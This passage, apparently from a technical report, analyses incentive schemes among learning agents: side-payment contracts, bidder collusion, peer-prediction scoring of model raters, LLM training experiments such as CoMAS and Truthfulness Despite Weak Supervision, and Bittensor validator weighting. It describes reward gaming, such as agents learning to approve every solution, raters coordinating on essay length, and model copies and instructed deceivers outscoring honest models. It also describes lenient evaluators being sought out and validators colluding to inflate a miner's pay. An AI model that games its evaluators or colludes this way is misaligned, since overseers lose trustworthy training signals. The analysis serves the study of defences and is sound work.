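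The payer can also be fooled into rewarding useless actions. Yang and colleagues periodically tested a trained apple collector from Cleanup with three scripted partners: one that cleaned the river, one that fired the cleaning beam but missed, and one that only moved around. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, the collector paid much more for successful cleaning than for misses. After 40,000 episodes, it was paying for misses too. The collector's real partner had probably stopped missing by then, so the collector may have forgotten the difference.

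An incentive function is a learned score, so other agents can hack it like any other score. No agent in the experiment learned to miss on purpose, but after 40,000 episodes one could have been rewarded for doing so. Yang and colleagues' results in Escape Room suggest that one remedy is to keep some random mistakes in every agent's behaviour, so that the agent giving rewards continues to see examples of bad work.

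Mutual acknowledgement lets a recipient object to a payment. Thomy Phan and colleagues proposed the method, called MATE, in 2022. As *MEDIATE* (2024) describes it, an agent whose situation is improving sends its neighbours a token of fixed value. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward, checks whether its situation has improved, and sends back a positive token if it has or a negative one if it hasn't.

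This protects an exploited partner only if the token is small enough. Suppose the partner in the prisoner's dilemma gets −3 from the game and compares its total with the −2 of mutual defection. A token of 0.5 raises its total to −2.5, so it objects. A token of 1.5 raises its total to −1.5, so it approves, although it still gets −3 from the game itself. *MEDIATE* identifies the need to set the token in advance as the method's central limitation and tries to remove it. The check also relies on agents reporting honestly, because an agent that always answered with a negative token could penalise neighbours that had done nothing wrong.

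### Contracts on observed actions

An agent that cooperates in return for a promised gift has no guarantee of receiving it, because the other agent can keep the money. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) replaces gifts with contracts. One agent proposes a list of transfers that depend on what the agents do. The contract takes effect only if every other agent accepts, and the training environment then makes the transfers automatically. The transfers always add up to zero, so a contract can't create money.

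In the prisoner's dilemma, the contract might require a defector to pay the other player 1.5:

| | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the contract | −1 each | 0 for the defector, −3 for the other | −2 each |
| With the contract | −1 each | −1.5 each | −2 each |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both also prefer to sign, since without the contract they would both defect and lose 2.

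Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts can solve any such dilemma, under strong conditions. The agents must see the full state of the game and everyone's actions, and be able to write contracts about any of it, with transfers as large as the game's total stakes. They must also act rationally at every stage, which rules out empty threats. Every equilibrium then gives the group the highest possible total reward.

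The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The other agents reject any contract that leaves them worse off than having none, so the proposer can get at most the best possible total minus what the others would earn without a contract. A suitable contract achieves this maximum, so the proposer does best when the total is as high as possible, and it keeps the entire gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best total is −2 and the partner would get −2 without a contract, which leaves the proposer with 0. It could get this by adding a signing fee of 1, paid by the partner, to the contract in the table. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this split is unfair in many settings.

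If the contract can't refer to actions directly, the resulting state must show whether an agent broke the plan and which one did. Otherwise agents can collect payments they haven't earned. For example, a Cleanup contract that paid for each shot of the cleaning beam, instead of each clean square, would also pay for misses. The theorem also concerns the agents' total reward, not the designer's objective, so if the agents can earn the most by fooling a checker together, a contract helps them do it.

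Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, including Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic merge. They report that in complex games such as Cleanup and Harvest, their training method came close to or beat a single controller of all the agents given the same number of steps. A standard learning algorithm with contracts also came close to the best possible result in several games. But the environment enforced every contract, so the tests did not cover what happens when someone can break a promise or falsify the record.

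### When every player makes its own promises

Contracts work so well partly because one agent makes the proposal and the others can only accept or reject it. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000; journal version 2005) study what happens when everyone can make binding promises at the same time. Before the game starts, each player announces what it will pay the others for each possible outcome. They assume that players know all the payoffs and that making promises costs nothing.

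Their main example is a public good that two players can each pay 5 to help provide. One contribution is worth 4 to each player, and a second is worth another 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one does, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. Without promises, neither contributes.

If each player promised the other 2 for contributing, neither would gain by withholding its contribution, because it would lose the 2. But if only A could make promises, A would do better to contribute nothing and offer B 1.01. B would get −1 + 1.01 = 0.01 for contributing, slightly better than nothing, and A would get 4 − 1.01 = 2.99. B would do the same in A's place.

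Jackson and Wilkie prove that, when two players make promises without randomising, an outcome can last only if each player gets at least what it could have secured as the only one making promises. A player can always cancel the other's promises by promising to hand back whatever the other promises to pay. Here each could secure about 3, for a total of about 6, but the best outcome is worth only 4 in total. The players therefore end up choosing their promises at random, and the result is inefficient.

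Small changes in the payoffs can reverse this result. If players get 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0, promises can support cooperation. In other games, promises do harm. Jackson and Wilkie describe one in which both players already get 2 at an efficient equilibrium, but that equilibrium doesn't survive because each player could use promises to steer play towards an outcome that gives it 3 and the other nothing.

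Promises are more useful with three or more players, because a player can then use them to bind itself. Suppose A promises to pay both B and C a large sum M if it ever defects. B would have to promise A 2M to make defection attractive again, but would get back only M. With two players, B could cancel the commitment at no net cost. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with at least three players every equilibrium of the original game survives, and that promises can also support any outcome that leaves everyone at least as well off as one of those equilibria.

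B and C could still cancel A's commitment by acting together, since each would get back the M it put in. A commitment that works against separate agents may therefore fail against two false identities run by one party.

*Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that equilibria are, in one sense, more efficient when two players take turns making promises than when they make them simultaneously.

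### Paying a rival to bid nothing

An outcome that is efficient for the players can be bad for everyone else. Jackson and Wilkie give the example of two firms that sell the same product, where the cheaper firm gets all the customers. Competition normally drives their profits to zero. But suppose each firm promises to pay the other half the monopoly profit if it undercuts the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts by a cent gains the other half of the market but must hand over what it gained. Both firms therefore keep the price high, and their customers pay more. Such promises can't support the monopoly outcome if the firms choose quantities instead of prices, because each firm could secure more on its own than its share of the monopoly profit.

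*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) shows how such arrangements can arise among automated bidders. Each user has a learning agent and decides in advance what that agent will pay the others for their actions. The agents then play many rounds and learn from their net earnings. The proofs assume "no-regret" learners, which over a long run earn on average almost as much as they would have by always taking the single best action in hindsight.

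If B values an item at 100, D values it at 50, and both bid honestly in a second-price auction, B wins and pays the seller 50. Suppose B's user sets two rules: B pays 1 to D whenever B bids 100 and D bids zero, and B pays D an enormous sum whenever B bids anything other than 100. B's agent then learns always to bid 100. D's agent would lose money by outbidding B, so it learns to bid zero and collect the 1. B wins every round and pays the seller nothing.

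The enormous payment keeps B's agent bidding 100, so after the learning phase B almost never has to make it. D's user could cancel the payment by promising to return it, but would gain nothing, because B's agent already earns about 99 a round by bidding 100 and would settle on a different bid only if that bid also won almost every time. With three or more bidders, B divides the enormous sum among its rivals. To bribe B, a rival would have to cover nearly all of the sum but would receive only its own share, so it would lose more than it could gain by winning. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that this works for any number of bidders, provided the top two values differ, and that no user could gain more than a tiny amount by changing its payments. They also prove that making no payments is unstable, because at least one user would gain by starting to make them.

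The scheme costs B more in a first-price auction, where D is tempted to break the agreement, as in the bidding rings described earlier. For a payment made whenever D bids zero, Kolumbus and colleagues calculate that the best amount for B is half of D's value, here 25. The first-price figures below follow from their formulas, and the seller's income is calculated from the bids they predict:

| Average per round | B | D | Seller | Total |
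|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest second-price bidding | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Second-price auction with payments | 99 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| First-price auction with payments | 56.25 | 25 | about 10 | about 91 |

The total falls in the first-price auction because D sometimes wins even though the item is worth less to D. In a simulation of 100,000 first-price auctions with these relative values, the learners' bids closely matched the prediction. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that when two bidders use a common class of no-regret algorithms, both are better off and the seller is worse off in every equilibrium with payments than in an auction without them.

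When agents bid for the right to act, the seller is the agent that did the previous piece of work. If the bidders can reward one another, the seller loses income, as it does to a bidding ring. Under a second-price rule with conserved money, it would get nothing for a state worth 100, and training would treat its useful work as worthless. This prediction is derived from the auction result, and none of these studies tested it in a chain of agents. In theory, a first-price market, like the one Gemp and colleagues ran with language-model agents, would lose less of this training signal. The theory would apply to their market only if the agents' owners could arrange outside payments and the bidders learned in a similar way.

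### Who is left out of the payments

Payments between players cancel out in the group's total, as they did for the coalitions in Economy of Minds. So if the players gain as a group, either they are getting more from the task or someone outside the group is getting less. In Escape Room, the extra 9 comes from the task, and no one else is affected. In the second-price auction, the bidders' extra 50 comes from the seller.

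Kolumbus and colleagues prove that with two players and no outsiders, neither player is worse off in an equilibrium with payments than without them. A player that would otherwise be worse off can send back what it receives and make no other payments, which restores the original game. This is consistent with Jackson and Wilkie's finding that promises can destroy a good equilibrium, because the players in their example choose promises at random, and a player can't exactly cancel a promise it can't predict.

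With more players, a single payer can sometimes profit by moving everyone to a better outcome. The players' total payoff must rise by more than the others need to gain before they will go along. If a better outcome adds 30 to the total and two other players must each end up 10 better off, the payer keeps 10. But a third player can't always protect itself from a deal between two others, because cancelling out their payments may cost it more than it would lose from the deal. The seller in the auction is in an even weaker position, since it isn't one of the players who set payments.

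Giving everyone affected a veto would prevent the seller's loss. The contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues give a veto to each agent, but not to a customer, seller or designer outside the game. A laboratory that runs all the agents can also block or record every transfer, but this is harder in open markets. Kolumbus and colleagues point to blockchain trading, where bots already pay, largely without regulation, to have their transactions carried out first.

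A designer who can't see the transfers might be able to detect them by paying the agents too. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) studies an outside party that pays no-regret learners and infers their preferences from how they respond. If D were being paid to bid zero, its responses would reflect that income, so in principle the method could reveal it. The test could be expensive, though. In one of the paper's constructions, the outsider has to pay an agent 1 in every round to keep it choosing the action that reveals the other agents' preferences.

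## Models that score one another and are paid for it

Many tasks have no reliable checker. A laboratory may want to train a model on questions nobody has answered, or a teacher may have too many essays to mark. The designer can then ask several agents for judgements and pay each agent according to how its judgement compares with the others'. The money is still external reward, because the designer supplies it, but the agents' judgements determine the amount.

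### Payment for agreement

The simplest rule pays two raters 1 each when they give the same answer and nothing when they differ. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and each rater is independently right 80% of the time. Truthful raters agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so each earns 0.68 on average. If both always say yes, they agree every time and earn 1 each without reading the questions.

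When both raters answer truthfully, neither gains by switching alone, since always saying yes against a truthful partner earns only 0.5. But if one rater answers without considering the question and says yes more than about 26% of the time, the other does best by always saying yes. Two half-trained agents could therefore end up giving constant answers without communicating.

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better rule in 2005, called peer prediction. As Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, describe it, the rule works out what a rater's answer implies about another rater's answer, then pays for the accuracy of that prediction. In the example, a rater that sees a yes should expect its peer to say yes 68% of the time. One standard formula pays 1 minus the squared error of the prediction:

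| Rater sees a yes | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Says yes, peer truthful | 0.78 |
| Says no, peer truthful | 0.65 |
| Says yes, peer always says yes | 0.90 |

Honesty is the best reply to an honest peer. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits the 2005 rule as the first to make honesty strictly the best reply in this case without checking any answers. This guarantee is weaker than that of a second-price auction for a single item, where honesty is best whatever the other bidders do. The last row shows that two raters who always say yes earn more than two honest ones.

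No formula can fix this for a single yes-or-no question and two raters. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that any rule of this kind which makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. The 2005 rule also requires the designer to know the 68% in advance. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways around this: asking raters what they expect others to say, or comparing their answers across many tasks.

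### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh took the second route in 2013. Their rule has three steps:

1. Both raters answer several questions, at least one of them in common.
2. The system secretly chooses a shared question and pays each rater 1 if their answers to it match.
3. It then takes one rater's answer to a second question and the other's answer to a third, and deducts 1 if those match.

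Raters who always say yes match on unrelated questions as often as on the same one, so the deduction cancels their pay. The figures below use the earlier example:

| Strategies | Match on the same question | Match on different questions | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Both always say yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both guess at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| One truthful, one always says yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
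| Both report the opposite of what they see | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One truthful, one reports the opposite | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that, under their payment rule for yes-or-no questions, two raters can't earn more than they would by both answering honestly, and can earn as much only by both swapping yes and no. Shnayder and colleagues, who give a simpler proof, doubt that swapping matters in practice, since raters would have to coordinate on it for no gain. But two copies of one network would coordinate automatically, and the payments alone could not move them back to the right labels. A few questions with known answers would reveal the swap.

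Constant answers also remain an equilibrium, even though the correction makes them unprofitable. If one rater always answers yes, the other earns 0 whatever it does, so it has no incentive to start reading the questions. Likewise, in a population where every rater gives constant answers, a single rater that switches to honest ones earns no more than before.

The proof assumes that the tasks are independent and look alike in advance, that the raters do not know which tasks the system will use for the deduction, and that the raters' observations are positively correlated. It also assumes that each rater cares only about its payment. This excludes a restaurant critic who wants to send customers to a friend, and would also exclude an agent that gains elsewhere when its partner's work gets a high score.

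The payment for honest work must also cover the cost of the effort, and the corrected payment is small when most answers are the same. Suppose 90% of the correct answers are yes and the raters are still right 80% of the time. They still agree on 68% of shared questions, but now match on 61.5% of unrelated ones, so honest raters earn only the difference, about 0.065. A designer who knows roughly what the effort costs can scale up the payments to cover it.

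With more than two possible answers, the raters can cheat in a new way. On a five-point essay scale, a rater who sees a 1 should expect its peer to report a 1 or a 2. Both can raise their pay by reporting 1 whenever they see a 1 or a 2. The proof rules this out only if seeing one grade makes it less likely that the peer saw any other grade. Shnayder and colleagues tested that condition on 325,523 student assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more.

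Shnayder and colleagues propose a rule that treats any two positively correlated grades as a match, so a rater gains nothing by reporting 1 for a 2. They prove that under this rule honesty always pays at least as much as any other joint strategy, and strictly more than ignoring the work. A designer who doesn't know which grades are correlated can estimate this from the reports, but the number of tasks required grows quickly with the number of grades.

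### Coordinating on something cheaper than the truth

All of these proofs assume that a rater who skips the work learns nothing about the item. But a student who glances at an essay can see how long it is. Suppose two students report "good" for every essay longer than the median and "bad" for the rest. They always agree on the same essay and agree half the time on different ones. The correction designed to penalise lazy raters therefore pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each, nearly three times the 0.18 that honest reading earns.

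Gao and colleagues prove that no peer-prediction rule can, in general, prevent agents from coordinating on something like essay length instead of reporting honestly, if the rule uses only their reports and is designed without knowing the distribution of true observations. Such a rule can't distinguish the shared pattern the designer wanted from another one. If essay length produces the better-paid pattern, coordinating on length pays more than honest reporting. Even if the two patterns are identical, using length is more profitable because it takes no effort to observe.

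Shnayder and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the alternatives available to raters. Under their rule, raters have no reason to switch if the intended observation produces more excess agreement than any easy-to-observe feature could. That condition fails in this example because essay length produces excess agreement of 0.5, compared with 0.18 for the intended observation. The condition is more likely to hold for tasks where careful raters agree strongly and often give different answers to different items. A designer would also have to think of every feature that raters might use.

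Gao and colleagues suggest that if a trusted grader can check some of the items, the designer should stop paying raters for agreeing with each other. The grader marks an item with probability p, and the rater earns money for matching that mark. Otherwise the rater receives a fixed amount. Each rater's pay then doesn't depend on the other raters, so they can't raise their pay by coordinating.

The numbers in this comparison are invented. Suppose reading an essay costs a rater 0.03 and the trusted grader is always right. With the same deduction for chance matches, an honest rater earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on a checked essay, and a rater that reports length earns 0. If the designer checks a fraction p of essays, reading is worthwhile when 0.3p exceeds 0.03, so the designer has to check just over 10%.

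If the designer instead keeps the agreement payments for unchecked essays, honesty beats coordinated reporting of length only when

0.3p + 0.18(1 − p) − 0.03 > 0.5(1 − p),

which requires p above about 56%. Most of those checks do nothing except offset the reward for coordinating. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, adding spot checks to any of the dozen or so peer-prediction rules they examined requires at least as many checks as the simpler scheme. They count only the checks, not the money paid out, which is reasonable for grades or training rewards but not for dollars.

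The evidence from people is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully under peer prediction and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. They also report that their spot-checking scheme worked well in a large class over three years. Learning programs may behave differently from students. Shnayder and colleagues cite a simulation of simple learners in which honesty was much more stable under rules that made it the best-paid strategy.

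### Raters with the same weights or training data

Two copies of a model don't need to coordinate on an easily computed feature, because they already tend to give the same answers. Suppose both are right 80% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes. They always match on the same question, so the corrected rule pays each of them 0.5. Two independent models with the same accuracy would each earn 0.18. Selection would therefore favour the copies, though they are no more accurate and together give the designer less information.

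A copy can even earn less by improving. If one copy learns to answer every question correctly while the other stays at 80%, they match 80% of the time and the improved copy earns only 0.3, less than if it had kept its errors. These are calculations from the payment rule, not experimental results. Models that only share training data would fall somewhere in between, depending on how many of their mistakes coincide.

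A method called TTRL offers a partial test. It asks one model the same question many times and rewards the answers that match the majority. *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou et al., 2025) compared it with a new training scheme. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, TTRL raised accuracy from 85.4% to 88.2% when the trained model voted over several of its own answers, but lowered it from 52.6% to 41.0% when copies of the model worked together in a multi-agent conversation system.

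Majority voting doesn't work for coding and science questions, so Xue and colleagues used placeholder rewards for them, which may have caused some or all of the fall. The gain on GSM8K shows that agreement can be a useful training signal when a model is already usually right.

### Tests of peer prediction on language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to long written answers. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, doesn't judge the answers. It estimates how likely one participant's text is, before and after reading another's. The participant whose text it has read earns

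log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

If reading one answer doubles the probability the expert gives the other, the payment is ln 2, about 0.69. If it halves the probability, the participant loses the same amount.

Qiu and colleagues prove that answering honestly is an equilibrium if everyone has the same beliefs about how answers are related, and that no other equilibrium pays more. When beliefs differ, honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts whose beliefs are drawn independently from one population. Qiu and colleagues consider one agent deviating at a time and say that their proofs do not cover collusion.

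In their training experiment, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, with a model of only 135 million parameters as the expert. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge.

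Two features of the design made the task easier than it would be in an open market. Four copies of Llama wrote the answers and only one was instructed to deceive, so most answers were honest. The pairs were also fixed before training, so the model couldn't try out new answers to see what raised its score. The experiment shows that the scores contained useful information about truthfulness, but it gives little evidence about what agents would do if they could keep searching for ways to raise their scores.

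Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive participants among four copies of Llama. When a 7-billion-parameter expert computed the scores, a single deceiver earned less than the honest models, but two or three deceivers earned more. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still earned more when there were two deceivers, and results varied by subject when there were three. The deceivers were following instructions and hadn't learned to cooperate, so deception by half the participants, even without coordination, was enough to reverse which group the larger expert scored higher.

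Small experts also had the advantage when the participants came from three model families and half of them were deceptive, and with a model that had become misleading through training on human feedback. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so honest testimony is more valuable and misleading testimony more damaging than with a capable juror, who can work out the answer alone.

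But a test of correctness shows how much depends on the choice of expert. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right:

| Size of scoring model | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

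Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even for good scores. That explains small correlations but not negative ones. With the largest expert, wrong answers earned more than right ones on average. Results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematics topics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

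A smaller expert does not always do better either. When pairs of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models answered, one honestly and one deceptively, a 0.5-billion-parameter expert scored the honest one higher 80% of the time, a 3-billion-parameter expert 44% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter expert 74% of the time. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing candidate experts on a small set of tasks with known answers, which brings back some of the trusted checking that peer prediction was supposed to replace.

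Writing style could be an easy feature to exploit here, because the score covers whole answers of 300 to 1,000 words. Suppose a participant's style makes each of 500 words in another answer 1% more predictable. That earns 500 × ln 1.01, or about 5.0. Revealing which of four equally likely options the other participant chose earns only ln 4, or about 1.4. Participants could therefore profit more by writing alike than by reasoning well. This follows from the formula. The experiments with different model families make it less likely that style alone explains the results, but no participant in them was learning to exploit this effect.

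The published pseudocode also has a simpler loophole, because it goes through every pair of answers, including each answer paired with itself. A long, unusual text is very improbable before the expert reads it and easy to predict afterwards. Taken literally, the pseudocode would give such a text a large payment even if it were nonsense. An implementation has to skip the pairs that match an answer with itself.

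### Agents that train on one another's verdicts

CoMAS, the scheme developed by Xue and colleagues, uses scores from inside the population to train the models themselves. In the main experiment, four copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on 2,000 problems in mathematics, coding and science. One agent, drawn at random, proposes a solution. Another random draw selects an evaluator, which looks for mistakes. A third selects a scorer, which reads both texts and gives the solution a mark from 1 (fatally wrong) to 3 (correct). The payments are

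solver: (mark − 1)/2, evaluator: (3 − mark)/2.

A mark of 3 gives the solver 1 and the evaluator 0, and a mark of 1 does the reverse. The two payments always add up to 1, so the pair can't gain by approving bad work together. The scorer earns nothing for a properly formatted mark and loses 1 for an unreadable one.

Training raised single agents' accuracy modestly, from 84.0% to 85.4% on GSM8K and from 68.9% to 70.7% on a coding test. When the agents worked together in the conversation system where TTRL had performed poorly, their GSM8K accuracy rose from 52.6% to 72.4%.

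Xue and colleagues then removed parts of the scheme. In one version, which had no separate scorer, evaluators approved or rejected solutions directly. Solvers were rewarded according to the share of approvals they received, and evaluators for being consistent with one another. The average reward started at around 0.8 and climbed towards 1.0 as the agents learned to approve everything. This is the agreement problem from the start of the section, observed in trained language models. In another version, which had no evaluator, the agents judged solutions without a critique. They became increasingly strict, and the average reward fell.

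The averages below are calculated from the results that Xue and colleagues list for seven benchmarks:

| Version | One answer (%) | Vote over several answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Full scheme, four agents | 55.7 | 58.9 |
| Full scheme, two agents | 54.5 | 57.8 |
| No scorer | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| No evaluator | 53.4 | 56.2 |

Without a scorer, the reward came close to its maximum while accuracy ended slightly below where it had started, so almost all of the apparent improvement was false. Xue and colleagues compare the reduced versions with the four-agent scheme, but state that these experiments used two agents. Compared with the two-agent scheme, the loss from removing the scorer is only 0.4 points on single answers and 1.1 on votes.

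Under the full scheme, each solver and evaluator split a total reward of exactly 1, so the mean is 0.5 whether or not the marks are accurate. The paper also takes the steady average reward of about 0.5 as a sign of stable training, but the payment rule guarantees that average. The fixed total prevents inflation, but it also means the designer can't use the average reward to detect bad scoring.

A better check is to compare the marks with a trusted verifier, which Xue and colleagues did at several points in training:

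| Training step | Accuracy (%) | Approved solutions that were correct (%) | Correct solutions that were approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.4 | 39.5 | 20.3 |
| 10 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| 20 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 35.0 |
| 30 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 29.0 |

Xue and colleagues conclude that the rewards became more accurate as the agents improved. That is true of the third column, but the last column falls after step 10. By the end, about seven in ten correct solutions were rejected, and half of the approved solutions were wrong. The agents still improved, so even a poor signal can help if it is right slightly more often than not.

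One sample dialogue shows that a score can be right for the wrong reason. The problem was to find the length of a copper wire, which is about 5,000 cm. The solver mixed up millimetres and centimetres and got 49.14 cm. The evaluator noticed the wrong unit, but also listed mistakes that weren't there and arrived at 49.14 cm itself. The scorer gave the solution a 1, attributing the mistake to the value of π. The evaluator therefore earned the full reward for a critique that was mostly wrong.

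Because the scorer earns the same for any readable mark, its payment gives it no direct reason to favour one agent over another, but also no reason to score better. If training rewarded agents for their combined income, the scorer would have a reason to favour its partner, since it could give that partner a 3 every time and take the whole reward from an outside evaluator. The random draws make such a partnership harder to use, but a group that made up most of the pool would often fill both roles.

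Mixing different models helped in most tests. When Xue and colleagues paired Qwen with a Llama model instead of a second Qwen, the average gain from training rose from 0.9 to 2.8 points when models voted over several answers. In the conversation system, however, the mixed pair did worse than two Qwen models on most benchmarks. The gains may have come from models with different errors being better critics of each other, or from Llama having knowledge that Qwen lacked.

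### Evaluators that the student chooses and pays

OpenBlock Labs' *Pay-to-Learn* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the model being trained chooses its own evaluator, whereas CoMAS assigns evaluators at random. Specialist evaluators publish "agent cards" describing their expertise. The model reads the cards, picks an evaluator and sends it work such as code. The evaluator returns a critique, a numerical reward and a confidence score, and receives $0.001 in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Payment settles in about three seconds.

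OpenBlock Labs argue that good evaluators will attract more students and that poor ones will have to improve or leave. This works if students choose the evaluators that help them improve. But the evaluator also supplies the reward that trains the student. If one evaluator gives an average of 0.9 and a more accurate one gives 0.6 for the same work, a student that learns to maximise its reward will choose the first. Competition then favours inflated scores, even if no evaluator inflates them deliberately.

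Companies that issue bonds face a similar choice when they hire the agencies that rate them. Economists call seeking several ratings and using the most favourable "ratings shopping". It inflates the published rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose two evaluators are each equally likely to score a piece of work 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, independently of each other. A student that keeps the higher score will be scored 0.05 too high on average. If it buys ten such scores for a total of one cent, the highest is almost certain to be 0.1 too high.

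The comparison with bond issuers has limits. An inflated rating helps an issuer persuade investors, even if the issuer knows the truth. A student model has a reason to prefer accurate feedback if an outside test will later judge it and the result affects how it chooses evaluators. It has no such reason if only the purchased rewards shape its training.

OpenBlock Labs showed that the payments work, but reported no training results and no test of whether evaluators inflate their scores or students seek out lenient evaluators. The obvious precautions are to have someone other than the student assign the evaluator, and to base part of the evaluator's pay on whether its scores match occasional trusted checks. Random assignment alone would stop students from choosing lenient evaluators, but an evaluator paid a fixed fee could still return any score without assessing the student's work.

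## Bittensor, where validators decide who is paid

Bittensor is a live blockchain network where some participants do machine-learning work and others grade it. The grades determine how the network divides newly issued tokens, called TAO, which trade for real money. Unlike the students in OpenBlock Labs' demonstration, participants can't pick a lenient grader, but one party can run both a grader and some of the accounts it grades. Bittensor's main defence is to compare each grader with the others, so it depends on most of them being honest.

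### From stake and weights to payouts

Bittensor is divided into markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, such as answering prompts, storing data or training a model. The owner of a subnet designs the task and decides how to test it. Miners do the work, and validators test it and give each miner a number called a weight. Validators also commit tokens, called stake. Some of this stake can come from other token holders, who receive a share of the validator's income. A validator with more stake has more influence over the payouts.

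About every 360 blocks of the blockchain, a period called a tempo, the network turns the weights into payments. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the calculation:

1. For each miner, the network finds the highest weight that validators with at least half the stake support. A validator supports every weight up to the one it gave. The result is the miner's consensus weight.
2. The network cuts any higher weight down to the consensus weight.
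3. It multiplies each remaining weight by the validator's share of the stake and adds up the results for each miner. Miners divide half of the tokens in proportion to these totals.
4. It works out what fraction of each miner's total came from each validator. This fraction is the validator's bond with that miner. Validators divide the other half of the tokens according to their bonds, and a bond with a high-earning miner is worth more.

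Write Sᵢ for validator i's share of the stake and Wᵢⱼ for the weight it gives miner j. The consensus weight W̄ⱼ is the largest w for which the validators with Wᵢⱼ ≥ w hold at least a fraction κ of the stake. The miner's total is then

Rⱼ = Σᵢ Sᵢ · min(Wᵢⱼ, W̄ⱼ).

The threshold κ is normally one half. Bittensor's *kappa* gives the stored default as 32,767 out of 65,535, slightly below half, so a coalition with exactly half the stake can set a consensus weight. Only the network's central governance can change the threshold, not subnet owners.

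Bonds change gradually. Typically, a tenth of each bond reflects the current weights and the rest carries over from the previous tempo, which rewards validators for backing a good miner early. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide* describes a newer option that gives each bond its own rate of change.

The new tokens are external reward, because no participant pays them. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) reports that 18% of them went to the subnet's owner, 41% to miners and 41% to validators. Since February 2025, a subnet's share of the tokens has depended on how much stake token holders place behind it, so a poor subnet can lose income over time. Within a subnet, however, a larger share for one miner always means a smaller share for the others, and the miners could all do bad work and still divide the whole amount.

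### What happens to an inflated weight

Suppose validators A, B and C hold 30%, 35% and 35% of the stake. Miner X deserves a weight of 0.1 and miner Y deserves 0.9. B and C report these weights, but A secretly owns X and reports 1.0 for X and 0 for Y. Only A, with 30% of the stake, gives X a weight above 0.1, so the network cuts A's weight for X to 0.1.

The table shows the resulting payouts, calculated from the published formula after bonds have settled:

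| | All honest | A inflates, no clipping | A inflates, clipping | A and B inflate, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's share of miners' pay | 10% | 37% | 13.7% | 100% |
| A's share of validators' pay | 30% | 30% | 4.1% | 43.8% |
| B's share of validators' pay | 35% | 35% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| C's share of validators' pay | 35% | 35% | 47.9% | 5.1% |

Clipping does not quite return X's share to the 10% it would get if A were honest, because A has also withheld weight from Y, and the rule lowers high weights without raising low ones. But A's own earnings fall sharply, because it no longer has a bond with Y, which earns most of the miners' pay. A and X together receive 8.9% of the tokens, compared with 20% if A had been honest.

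Bonds change gradually, which delays this penalty. The pair would receive 20.6% in the first tempo and less than 20% from the second onwards. By default, the network also uses the clipped weights to calculate bonds. If a subnet turned this bond penalty off, A would receive 11.1% of the validators' pay instead of 4.1%.

If B joins A in giving X everything, the two hold 65% of the stake and their weight of 1.0 for X stands. The consensus weight for Y is then zero, so the rule cuts C's honest weight of 0.9 for Y to zero. Y earns nothing, and C's share of the validators' pay drops from 35% to 5.1%. The rule's only information about quality is the validators' weights, so it penalises whichever side has less stake.

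### How a minority can grow

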